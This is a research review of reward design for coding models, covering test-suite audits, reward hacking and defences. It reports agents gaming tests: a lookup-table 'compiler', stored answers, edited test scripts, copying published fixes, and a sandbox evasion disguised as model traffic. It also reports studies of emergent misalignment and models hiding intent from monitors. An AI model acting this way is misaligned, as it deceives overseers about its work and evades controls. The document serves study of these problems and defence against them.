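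On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repository tasks from open-source Python projects, the model solved 26.0 percent of tasks before training, 34.6 percent after training on the all-or-nothing reward and 38.3 percent with the new method. Most of the new method's lead over the all-or-nothing reward came from its second component, which also scores the repository at points during the attempt when the model ran its own tests. The new weights alone reached 35.8 percent, and because each method had only one training run, that 1.2-point lead could be due to chance. The weights alone had a larger lead on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, with 19.9 percent against 16.5. Partial credit may therefore be useful for repository tasks, but only after substantial corrections.

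### From CodeRL to the 2026 model reports

Training on test results is older than GRPO. CodeRL (2022) combined unit-test results with a learned critic, according to *CodeMidas* (2026). A critic is a second model that estimates how good an output is. RLTF (2023) used the continuous loop and the fraction-of-tests reward described earlier. StepCoder (2024) first gave the model most of a correct solution to complete, then gave it less and less. It also excluded lines that the tests never executed from the update. In RLEF (2024), the model could revise its program after seeing the results of some tests, while other tests decided the reward.

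Systems from 2026 mostly use simple rewards and devote more effort to the tasks. *CodeMidas* uses GRPO with automatically written tests and no critic. The coding stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, gives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise, with no credit for intermediate steps. The tests enter the sandbox only after the model has finished. Each reward takes a lot of computation because an attempt can involve hundreds of commands, and the run used only about 4,000 tasks.

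The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger collection. Alibaba's Qwen team took past fixes from GitHub and also inserted bugs into working projects. The inserted bugs alone produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages. The team kept a bug only if existing tests failed with it and passed without it. In the final training, the reward depended on completing the whole task, with penalties for running out of turns and for malformed commands. For shorter tasks, the team also generated the tests and kept those on which most independently written solutions agreed.

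Checks like the one on inserted bugs show only that a suite rejects one broken version of the code and accepts one correct version. The suite may still accept other wrong patches or reject other correct ones, and audits in 2026 found many suites that do one or the other.

### Wrong patches that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for false accepts by having a language model write wrong patches on purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 had three rounds of attempts at each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using test failures from earlier rounds to guide later ones. A task counted as hackable if the project's own tests accepted at least one of the patches. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported that 14 tasks (28.5 percent) were hackable. On R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, the tests accepted a wrong patch in 4 of 16 usable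 tasks (25 percent) after a single attempt at each.

These figures count a patch as wrong if the model was trying to write a wrong one. Rajan later compared the patches' behaviour with the reference fix and found that three of the 14 tasks had accepted only the correct fix, which lowered the rate to 22.4 percent. It falls to 16.3 percent if only patches that a human reader labelled as hacks count, and to 8.2 percent if the patch has to fail on an input that the issue itself describes. The rate was higher with a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which found accepted patches that differed from the reference on 57.8 percent of the tasks when it saw part of the reference fix, and on 32.0 percent when it did not. The audit shows that weak suites are common, but it doesn't give a single rate that applies to other collections, because the result depends on the attacker and the definition of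 a wrong patch, and all 49 tasks come from two projects.

The November version of the audit uses stricter rules and newer benchmarks. A wrong patch counts only if it also fails an extra test that the reference fix passes. By that standard, 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2 were hackable, although the benchmark's maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing it. One accepted patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests, much like candidate D. On another 35 tasks, the tests accepted patches that Rajan could not classify as right or wrong. Two other recent benchmarks had fewer hackable tasks, with 9 of 112 on DeepSWE 1.1 and 2 of 62 on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

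An attack shows that wrong patches can pass a suite, but models that are trying to solve the task submit such patches much less often. Rajan confirmed as wrong 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9 percent) from five leading models on DeepSWE 1.1, and 9 of 384 rewarded attempts (2.3 percent) sampled from a public Nvidia training set. Both percentages are lower bounds on the share that is wrong.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher share of wrong patches. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter model, 26.1 percent were wrong and another 37.3 percent were undetermined. The model was weaker, and the definition of "wrong" was broader. Zhang and colleagues counted any patch that broke behaviour shared by the old code and the reference fix, whereas Rajan's count on DeepSWE included only patches that violated something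 stated in the instructions. Two of the researchers also checked 15 of the patches judged wrong, without knowing the verdicts. One agreed with the verdict on 10 patches and the other on 12. Correcting for that would lower the share of wrong patches to about one in five.

A test suite that accepts a wrong patch can be repaired by adding a test that the patch fails, but the new test may also be wrong. When Rajan had a language model write such tests, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. Adding one of those would have made the suite reject correct code instead of accepting wrong code. The June version of the paper reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired, based on another model's judgment that the remaining tests would catch the wrong patches. Later, running the tests on those patches confirmed at most two repairs among the eight tasks that were actually hackable.

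Rajan now accepts a repair only if the reference fix passes the new test and the wrong patch fails it. This produced working tests for all 23 hackable SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks and for 290 of 324 wrong fixes found in SWE-smith, another public training set. Each test rejects the patch it was written for, and perhaps similar ones, but other wrong patches may still pass.

### Correct patches that fail

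A test can also check for something that the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in the tests or description of 82 (59.4 percent). That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample consists of problems that a strong model found hard. The 82 flawed problems are 16 percent of the 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362.

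In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One problem is to add type hints to the diagrams that a tool draws of Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails at the import. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered functionality that was not in the task description. For example, the developers of a mathematics library fixed three separate issues in one change. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. Three engineers had screened every problem for such flaws when OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, so careful human review can miss them.

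OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Language-model agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers identified 249. Some tasks had tests that check too little of the requested feature, which leads to false accepts. The engineers labeled this the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 percent. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, so if 30 percent are broken, models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, either by guessing the unstated detail or because the tests are too lax.

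False rejects make a model look worse than it is on a benchmark, and they change what it learns when the tasks are used for training. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared every condition in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue for 2,001 of the 2,265 tasks in the audit. When either model objected to a condition, coding agents wrote a different fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. In 1,091 tasks, or 55 percent of those judged, the tests rejected a fix that at least one of the models considered reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 conditions without the models' verdicts, and for 33 of them both judged that the task left the matter open, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

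The errors were more common in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of 512 original tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes in 74 percent of the tasks that the 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to one task's description raised the number of attempts in which the model solved it from zero to seven out of eight.

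Tasks that the model never solves do little damage under GRPO, because all their rollouts earn 0 and so contribute nothing to the update. The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves are more harmful, and they supplied 19.5 percent of the groups that did contribute. One of them requires a warning that a feature of the data library pandas will be removed, but doesn't specify the wording. In one group, all eight rollouts added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the original developers' sentence, and four others failed only because they worded theirs differently. The update therefore rewarded the model for recalling a sentence, perhaps from pre-training, and penalised patches that did what the issue required.

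Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves. This removes many flawed tasks but leaves those that affect the updates. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train the same model three times on each of three sets of 512 tasks. The table gives the average percentage of benchmark tasks the model solved on its first attempt.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro V2 |
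|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |

Training on the audited tasks produced scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks, though the two sets had nearly the same average difficulty. Individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but averaged over both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. This is decent evidence that false rejects hurt this model, but the experiment used only one model, and the audited set also contained more hard tasks that were solvable. Adding 493 tests against false accepts made no detectable difference to the scores, but a difference would have been hard to detect because the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches.

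### Qualities that need their own tests

Even a suite without either kind of error checks only what its writers chose to test. Candidate B, for example, earns the full reward despite its SQL injection vulnerability unless someone adds a test that enters hostile text. Memory use, accessibility for blind users and the privacy of logged data likewise don't affect the reward unless someone tests for them. The Qwen team included tasks on writing secure code and repairing vulnerabilities, and had to make sure the checks for those tasks covered security as well as function.

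Speed is fairly easy to add because a computer can measure it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, uses this reward for its optimisation tasks:

reward = c × v

Here c is 1 if the outputs are correct, and v is 1 if the code's average speedup exceeds a threshold taken from a reference solution. Both are otherwise 0, so code earns a reward only if it is both correct and fast enough.

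*Multi-step SWE* scores an agent by the geometric mean of the speedups of the individual functions, counting any slowdown as no change. If one function becomes four times faster and another takes twice as long, the score is the square root of 4 × 1, or 2. With the slowdown included, it would be the square root of 4 × 0.5, or about 1.4. An agent can therefore make one function slower without losing credit for speeding up another.

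Readability is harder to test. Renaming every variable to a random letter, or copying twenty lines into five places, leaves every output unchanged, so functional tests give the same result. A static analyser can count repeated lines or flag short names, but somebody has to choose the rules and decide how much weight each one gets. The person who later changes the code may disagree with the score.

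## Passing the tests without doing the task

There are at least three ways a program can pass every test without doing the task, and each needs a different remedy. The simplest is a real attempt at the task with a mistake that the tests miss. If the hotel's suite contained only the tests for 100–150 and 90–300 euros, candidate C would pass it, even though it leaves out rooms priced exactly at a limit. A better test would catch this mistake.

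A program can also pass only the visible tests, like candidate D with its table of stored answers. Or the model can change the files and programs that determine whether it passes, or find the published fix and copy it. A copied fix may be correct, in which case no test will reveal the copying. But rewarding it teaches the model to look answers up, which doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

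Most researchers call fitted programs and interference reward hacking. Some also count honest mistakes, which is one reason why published rates differ so much.

### A compiler made of stored answers

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programs to write, from a data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a specification and a suite of tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test would do both in one query. The researchers measured the gap between the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests.

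One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked programs up in that table. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The software that managed the run kept the candidate with the best visible score, which was the table. Nobody was training a model here, but a pass-rate reward would also score the table higher. In a GRPO group with four copies of each program, each copy of the table would get an advantage of +1 and each copy of the real compiler −1.

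Deliberate exploits like this were rare in SpecBench. Much more of the gap between visible and held-out test results came from features that worked alone but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, because the agent had written separate code for joining, grouping and filtering. The grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had introduced.

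Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, though they accept that the agent didn't do it deliberately. It looks more like an honest mistake. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones despite nearly equal scores on the visible tests, as one would expect if they couldn't build the whole system. The worst gaps also grew with the size of the program, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size was a weak predictor (R² = 0.21).

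The researchers then added tests of combined features to the visible suite. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's gap rose by 25 points, and the gap barely changed on several other tasks. More tests seem to help when the model is able to write the program but can pass the existing visible tests without doing so.

### How often models do it

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) deliberately made hacking easy. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and put most of the tests, and the script that runs them, in a folder the agents could edit. Nine of the problems had unfair tests, such as ones that accepted only one of several valid outputs. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each agent showed each behaviour.

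| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers, 145 fair problems | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Changed test files, 145 fair problems | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Partial shortcut, 145 fair problems | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |
| Stored answers, 9 unfair problems | 44.4 | 33.3 | 22.2 |

A partial shortcut is a program that solves small inputs correctly but, for example, always prints 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, since it might be the model's best effort at a problem it couldn't solve.

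The agents stored answers far more often when the tests were unfair. There were only nine problems, so the percentages represent just four, three and two cases, but the direction makes sense because storing the expected answer may be the only way to pass a test that rejects correct programs. The false rejects that auditors found in repository tasks could therefore encourage hacking as well as penalise good code.

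Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, read 700 rollouts on 175 LiveCodeBench problems from a model already trained with test rewards, and found hacking patterns in 60, or 8.6 percent. In 56 of these, the model had stored sample inputs and outputs, and in the other four it printed a constant or a similar guess. Hacking added almost nothing to the model's benchmark score, because 59 of the 60 programs failed all the hidden tests and the one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm.

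The training reward may explain why the model wrote such programs anyway. It was −2 for code that didn't compile and otherwise five times the fraction of tests passed. If the stored samples matched two of a task's 20 tests, the program would earn 0.5, while a genuine attempt that passed no tests would earn 0. Wu and colleagues report that this kind of exploitation appears in the later stages of reinforcement learning, but they give no count from before that training.

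Another way to measure hacking is to make the tests contradict the task, so that an honest program can't pass. *Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes, gives rates for two Anthropic models on these impossible coding problems. Claude Mythos Preview hacked on 37.5 percent of them, or 20.0 percent when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked on 45.0 percent, or 37.5 percent when told not to. These rates show what a model does when it is stuck, so they are weak evidence of how often it hacks on ordinary work.

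Copying is the most common kind of interference in the published figures. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved in the original SWE-bench Pro. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those 351 tasks, so in about two thirds of the cases it didn't need to copy the fix. In a later test with the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts and downloaded the task's source repository in 25.

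Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models, compared a standard test set-up with a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2 percent under the standard set-up and 82.0 percent under the stricter one. Newer models generally had larger gaps between the two scores than older ones, though OpenAI's GPT models didn't show the same rise. But in EvilGenie, newer Anthropic reasoning models hacked less. The two results may be compatible, because EvilGenie mostly measured stored answers, while Cursor's scores included the effect of access to known fixes. Gabor and colleagues also caution that EvilGenie's problems stayed the same while models improved, so hacking may only have moved to harder tasks.

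### Why training amplifies a rare hack

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A correct kernel earned a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup over a reference program written with the PyTorch library, and one that gave wrong results earned 0.

In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program or wrapped its own code around it. A copy gives correct results at about the reference's speed, so it earns a reward of around 1.3. The model's real kernels mostly failed and earned nothing. Baronio and colleagues concluded that the copies were probably the only rollouts with a positive reward, and that GRPO's normalisation then reinforced them disproportionately.

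GRPO reinforces a success more strongly when fewer rollouts in the group succeed, and a hack counts as a success. In a group of 16 rollouts, a copy's advantage is about 3.87 if the other 15 fail, but about 0.88 if eight legitimate kernels also get the same reward.

Hacks also make up a larger share of the rewarded programs when the model rarely solves the task honestly. If 1 percent of rollouts are hacks, they are 2 percent of the rewarded programs when the model solves the task honestly half the time, and 91 percent when it does so once in a thousand attempts. Fine-tuning on accepted programs has the same problem, since hacks would be 91 percent of the training examples in the second case.

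Each update makes the hack more likely, so it appears in more groups and gets reinforced again. This stops only when nearly every rollout is a hack and all the rewards are equal. By then, an honest solution that gets the same reward has no advantage either, so the reward can't move the model back towards honest solutions. Kevin's reward is higher for an honest kernel that runs faster than the copy, but a weak model seldom writes one.

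Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which could write working kernels often enough to learn from them, but it still found a smaller shortcut. When a task combined several operations, the model rewrote the simple ones and used PyTorch for the slow one, which was the one worth speeding up. The researchers then gave 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's own functions for the computation. They don't report how often the hacks occurred before or after each change, so the paper supports the explanation but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

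Zhao and colleagues cite two results that link reinforcement learning to cheating. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that when 1 percent of the fine-tuning data contained cheating, later reinforcement learning led to severe hacking. Thaman (2026) found exploit rates of 0.6 percent without reinforcement learning and 13.9 percent with it.

### Recognising a hack

Gabor and colleagues compared three automatic ways of detecting hacks, including running held-out tests, and checked the flagged programs by hand. The held-out tests wrongly flagged a few genuine solutions that were too slow or failed on an edge case. Three of Claude Code's partial shortcuts passed every held-out test and so went undetected by this method. Some programs with stored answers failed the visible tests, so a researcher who looks only at passing programs will undercount hacking attempts.

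Another method flagged any change to the test files. It caught Gemini CLI editing the test script, but also flagged several cases where the agent had solved the problem and then deleted the script, apparently to tidy up.

The third method, asking a language model to judge the program, worked best. Two of the seven judges made no mistakes on the fair problems. However, there were only 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers mainly read programs that at least one method had flagged, so their figures probably leave out any hack that every method missed.

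Judges do worse on subtler hacks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents a set of 517 coding sessions, about half of which contain at least one of 54 kinds of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the hacks hard to spot, and three software engineers checked them. On a measure that counts both missed hacks and false alarms, the best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when given one session at a time and 63 percent when given several to compare. GRPO already produces several attempts at each task, so a judge could compare them in the same way during training.

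But if the judge's verdict becomes part of the reward, training also favours hacks that the judge misses. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches far more hacking than one that sees only its actions, but that training the model against the reasoning monitor teaches it to hide its intent.

### What else the training changes

A model that learns to cheat on tests might also start to misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded, such as attempting sabotage. Researchers call this spread of misbehavior emergent misalignment.

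In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether training a model to have a good character prevents either problem. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, a short set of rules for its behaviour, called a constitution, which included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. The model first learned from documents about the rules, then from example answers that followed them, and finally from rewards for following them.

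The researchers then trained both the original model and the character-trained versions in coding environments that rewarded hacking. On LiveCodeBench problems whose tests contradict the task, the original model's hack rate rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the character-trained models learned to hack too. Rewarding them for following the constitution in about a quarter of each training step didn't reduce the hacking, perhaps because those examples were single conversations and the hacking took place in long coding sessions.

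Character training did reduce hacking on short written tasks where the prompt reveals how to game the grading, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". The character-trained models hacked these tasks about half as often as the original model, even after training that rewarded hacking in code. But on altered repository tasks, language-model monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's, apparently because the character-trained models hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to spot.

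The wider side effects were small. All the models took harmful actions slightly more often in a separate agent test. One character-trained version lied more, but ordinary training on bug fixes also increased lying, so hacking may not be the cause. Severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero. Yudelson and colleagues (2026), whose coding environments the study used, had also reported hacking without severe misalignment.

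These results don't refute those of MacDiarmid and colleagues, because the studies used different models and training. Khursheed and colleagues tested only one fairly small model and ran the character training once for each version of the constitution. Every environment in the hacking stage was also hackable, which is unlikely in ordinary training. Together, the studies show that learned hacking sometimes spreads to other behaviour, but they don't establish under what conditions.

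### What each defence closes

SWE-bench Pro V2 combines most of the known defences. Dan and colleagues started with the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and had language models look for mismatches between the instructions and the tests. Twenty-three engineers then reviewed every problem flagged in the last round of audits. If an instruction left out something that the tests required, they added it and left the tests unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then had to solve the task from the new text. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. On all of these, the reference fix passes the tests and an empty patch fails them.

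The team also changed how the benchmark runs and grades attempts. The same defences apply to training, where an attempt that exploits the grader would otherwise earn a reward.

**Hiding the tests** that decide the reward keeps the model from copying their answers into a table. Held-out tests, which are also left out of the reward, don't prevent a hack but can reveal one, as they did with the stored-answer compiler. Neither kind helps if the tests are weak, as Rajan's audit showed for some of the V2 tasks.

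Before grading, the V2 grader restores the test files and test data that the agent changed, and removes any test files the agent wrote that clash with the hidden ones. This stops an agent from passing by editing a test. It also prevents some false rejects. In 44 earlier runs, the grader couldn't install the hidden tests because the agent had edited a file they also needed to change. But restoring these files doesn't undo changes to other software that the tests rely on. Dan and colleagues showed this with a scripted agent that got full marks without editing any source code.

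The grader takes only the agent's patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there. In a few tasks, agents that couldn't download a library had built a fake version of it outside the patch. Their solutions passed in their own sandboxes but failed in the fresh copy. This step wouldn't catch a fake library inside the patch, so the team also searches patches for signs of one.

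A repository stores earlier versions of the code, and a carelessly prepared copy can also contain later versions that include the fix. Dan and colleagues removed this history from the tasks, but the fix may still be on the internet.

While the agent works, the sandbox can connect only to the language model itself. A list of blocked sites would have to include every site that carries a copy of the code, though it would be easier to set up. In one run, Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to the model, and the sandbox blocked it. The network reopens for grading, after the agent has finished, because 32 tasks need to download something then.

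Blocking access to fixes can change scores a lot. Dan and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2026), who separately repaired the same benchmark. After Zheng and colleagues blocked such leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes.

Even with these measures, a model can reproduce a fix from memory without network access. The repositories and their fixes are older than the models tested, so the models may have seen them during pre-training. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the V2 tasks with all the defences in place. It may have recalled some of those solutions, and finding out how many would require tasks whose fixes have not been published.

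## When the model writes its own tests or specifications

Most code has no test suite that could serve as a reward. Writing one takes a developer's time, and even careful developers write tests that accept wrong programs or reject right ones. Language models write tests much faster, so researchers have tried letting the model being trained write the tests that determine its reward.

Test inputs are easy to invent, but the model has to solve the problem for each input to find the expected output, and that is close to the skill the training is supposed to teach. A wrong expected output makes the test reject correct programs and accept any program that makes the same mistake.

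### Learning from agreement

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, built Sol-Ver, a system in which one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, writes both the code and the tests. The model first wrote 103,280 programming problems, using snippets of published code as inspiration. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem.
2. It writes test inputs, including unusual ones such as an empty list, and works out the expected output for each input several times. The most common answer goes into the test.
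3. The system runs the solutions on the tests and scores each solution by the fraction of tests it passes. If a solution scores 1, the system treats both the solution and the tests as correct. Any lower score counts as a failure.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write more solutions and tests like the ones that agreed. A second stage, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The worse answers are solutions that failed tests treated as correct, and expected outputs that lost the vote in step 2.

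The table gives the results before training and after three rounds, in percent. The last row is the share of known wrong programs that passed the model's tests.

| | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 38.6 → 41.0 | 18.2 → 27.2 |
| Expected outputs that were right | 42.7 → 51.8 | 20.1 → 41.5 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 12.8 → 9.6 | 20.8 → 18.6 |

The tests improved more than the code did, but after three rounds nearly half of their expected outputs were still wrong on MBPP, and more than half on LiveCodeBench. Before training, picking the model's solution that passed the most of its own tests lowered accuracy on MBPP from 38.6 to 35.0 percent.

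The strict scoring rule keeps many of these bad tests out of the training data. In the first round, only 45 percent of the problems had a solution that passed all of its tests, and the system discarded the other problems. Lin and colleagues also tried accepting solutions that passed only some of their tests, however few. This doubled the number of DPO pairs to about 25,500, but the model then solved only 36.0 percent of MBPP, less than before any training. Requiring a score above 0.75 worked about as well as requiring a perfect score.

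### When code and tests share a mistake

Agreement between code and tests is evidence of correctness only if their errors tend to differ. Suppose a task asks for the numbers in a list between 10 and 20, and the person who wrote it means to include both endpoints. The model reads "between" as excluding them. Its program keeps a number x if 10 < x < 20, and its test requires the output [15] for the list [5, 10, 15, 20]. The program passes, so Sol-Ver's rule treats both the program and the test as correct.

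If another sample returns [10, 15, 20], it fails the test, and DPO uses it as the worse answer in a pair. Accepting a wrong program has caused a correct one to be rejected, and training pushes the model away from the right reading.

Taking a majority vote over several independent samples makes the tests match the model's usual reading of the phrase, so it helps only if that reading is right. If each sample misreads the phrase 30 percent of the time, a majority of nine samples is wrong about 10 percent of the time. At a misreading rate of 70 percent, the majority is wrong about 90 percent of the time.

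A trusted reference program works better. Running it on [5, 10, 15, 20] gives [10, 15, 20], which exposes the wrong expected output even if many samples agree with it. But someone must already have written a correct solution.

Another option is to check whether the tests catch incorrect programs. Mutation testing, as Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *RM -RF*, makes small changes to a program and counts how many of the changed versions fail the tests. It finds weak tests better than coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. For example, a test on the list [5, 15, 25] runs every line of the example program but passes under either reading of "between". *RM -RF* cites a study at Meta in which many of the tests that engineers accepted ran no new lines but caught more of the changed programs.

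Mutation testing assumes that the original program is correct and that the altered versions are wrong. If the model misread the task and wrote < where it needed <=, changing < to <= produces the correct program, and a test based on the same misreading gets credit for rejecting it. Whether the altered programs are wrong therefore has to be decided by some standard other than the model's own judgment.

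### Training the coder and the tester together

CURE, a system from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, gets that standard from human-written tests. For each of 4,500 competition problems, one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the system runs every program on every test. It also runs the programs on the problem's human-written tests and treats a program as correct if it passes all of them. A program's reward is the number of human-written tests it passes. A test's reward depends on how it sorts the programs:

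- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose 12 of the 16 programs include 10 and 20, and the other four exclude them. The test that expects [15] fails the correct programs and passes the four wrong ones, so it earns −4. A test that expects [10, 15, 20] earns +4. The test on [5, 15, 25] passes all 16 programs and earns 0. This scoring works only if the human-written tests include a number at one of the limits, because otherwise the four wrong programs would count as correct.

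Wang and colleagues also worked out when a model's tests can identify the better of two programs. Let p be the probability that a test is right, a the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. They assume that a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. With enough tests, a correct program almost certainly passes more of them than a wrong program does, provided that

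μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

is above zero. If p is 0.5, a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, then μ is 0.25, so the tests favour the correct program even though half of them are wrong. When code and tests share a misreading, b is much higher. If it is 0.7, μ falls to −0.05, and adding more tests makes the wrong program more likely to win.

In one of CURE's experiments, a was 36.5 percent and b was 9.1 percent after training with the reward above. With those values, μ is positive if more than about 13 percent of the tests are right. But these values of a and b are averages, and b could be far higher on an ambiguous task.

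Averaged over five benchmarks and two models, CURE raised the share of correct tests by 37.8 percentage points and the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 5.3. It also raised accuracy by 9.0 points when the model's own tests were used to choose among 16 programs. In another run, a trained 4-billion-parameter tester wrote all the tests used to reward a 14-billion-parameter model, and the larger model improved about as much as it did with human-written tests. The tester had itself been trained on human-written tests, so the method still depended on human data. But the result suggests that a tester trained on problems with good test suites could write usable tests for problems that have none.

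CURE's tester is given only the problem description, so it can't look for mistakes in a particular program. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, give an example in which a program must find how far each lantern must shine to light a whole street. One program checked the gaps between lanterns and the far end of the street but not the near end, and CURE's tests missed the error. A tester that reads the code could place lanterns at 8 and 9 on a street of length 10, for which the program would output 1 instead of 8. Their proposed system rewards a test only if a reference program confirms its expected output and the test exposes a mistake in the model's code.

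Letting the tester read the code is risky if the same model is also rewarded for passing, because it can write trivial tests that its program is sure to pass. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains two separate models. The coder earns more when its programs pass, and the tester earns more when they fail. A reference program checks each test and replaces any wrong expected output. Half of the tester's reward is for valid tests, because it would otherwise gain little from getting the expected outputs right. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on three benchmarks, for models of three sizes.

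| Source of the reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.2 | 60.8 | 68.4 |
| Human-written tests | 56.2 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| One model writes both, tester sees no code | 55.9 | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| Code-A1 | 57.0 | 66.2 | 70.7 |

Code-A1's lead over human-written tests is at most one point, so it is safer to conclude that its tests were about as good. They were clearly better in one case, where a program for finding three numbers that add up to zero passed the human-written tests despite mishandling repeated numbers. The tester learned to write lists such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] that exposed the error.

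In another experiment, the tester wrote only inputs, and the reference program supplied all the expected outputs. The smallest coder still averaged 56.6 percent, so most of the benefit to the coder seems to come from well-chosen inputs. But all 9,688 training problems came with a reference solution, which most code doesn't have.

### Easy tests as a route to reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied what a model does when it can make its own tests easier. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then wrote a program to solve it while able to see those tests. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program's reward.

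Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also reinforces the tests the model wrote before it. The model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, for example by giving them all the same expected output. In one problem in the dataset, the program must decide whether a triangle is isosceles. Ten isosceles triangles would all be correct tests, but a program that always returns True would pass every one. The length penalty would also favour that program over a real solution. As training went on, the measured reward rose, but the programs did badly on held-out tests.

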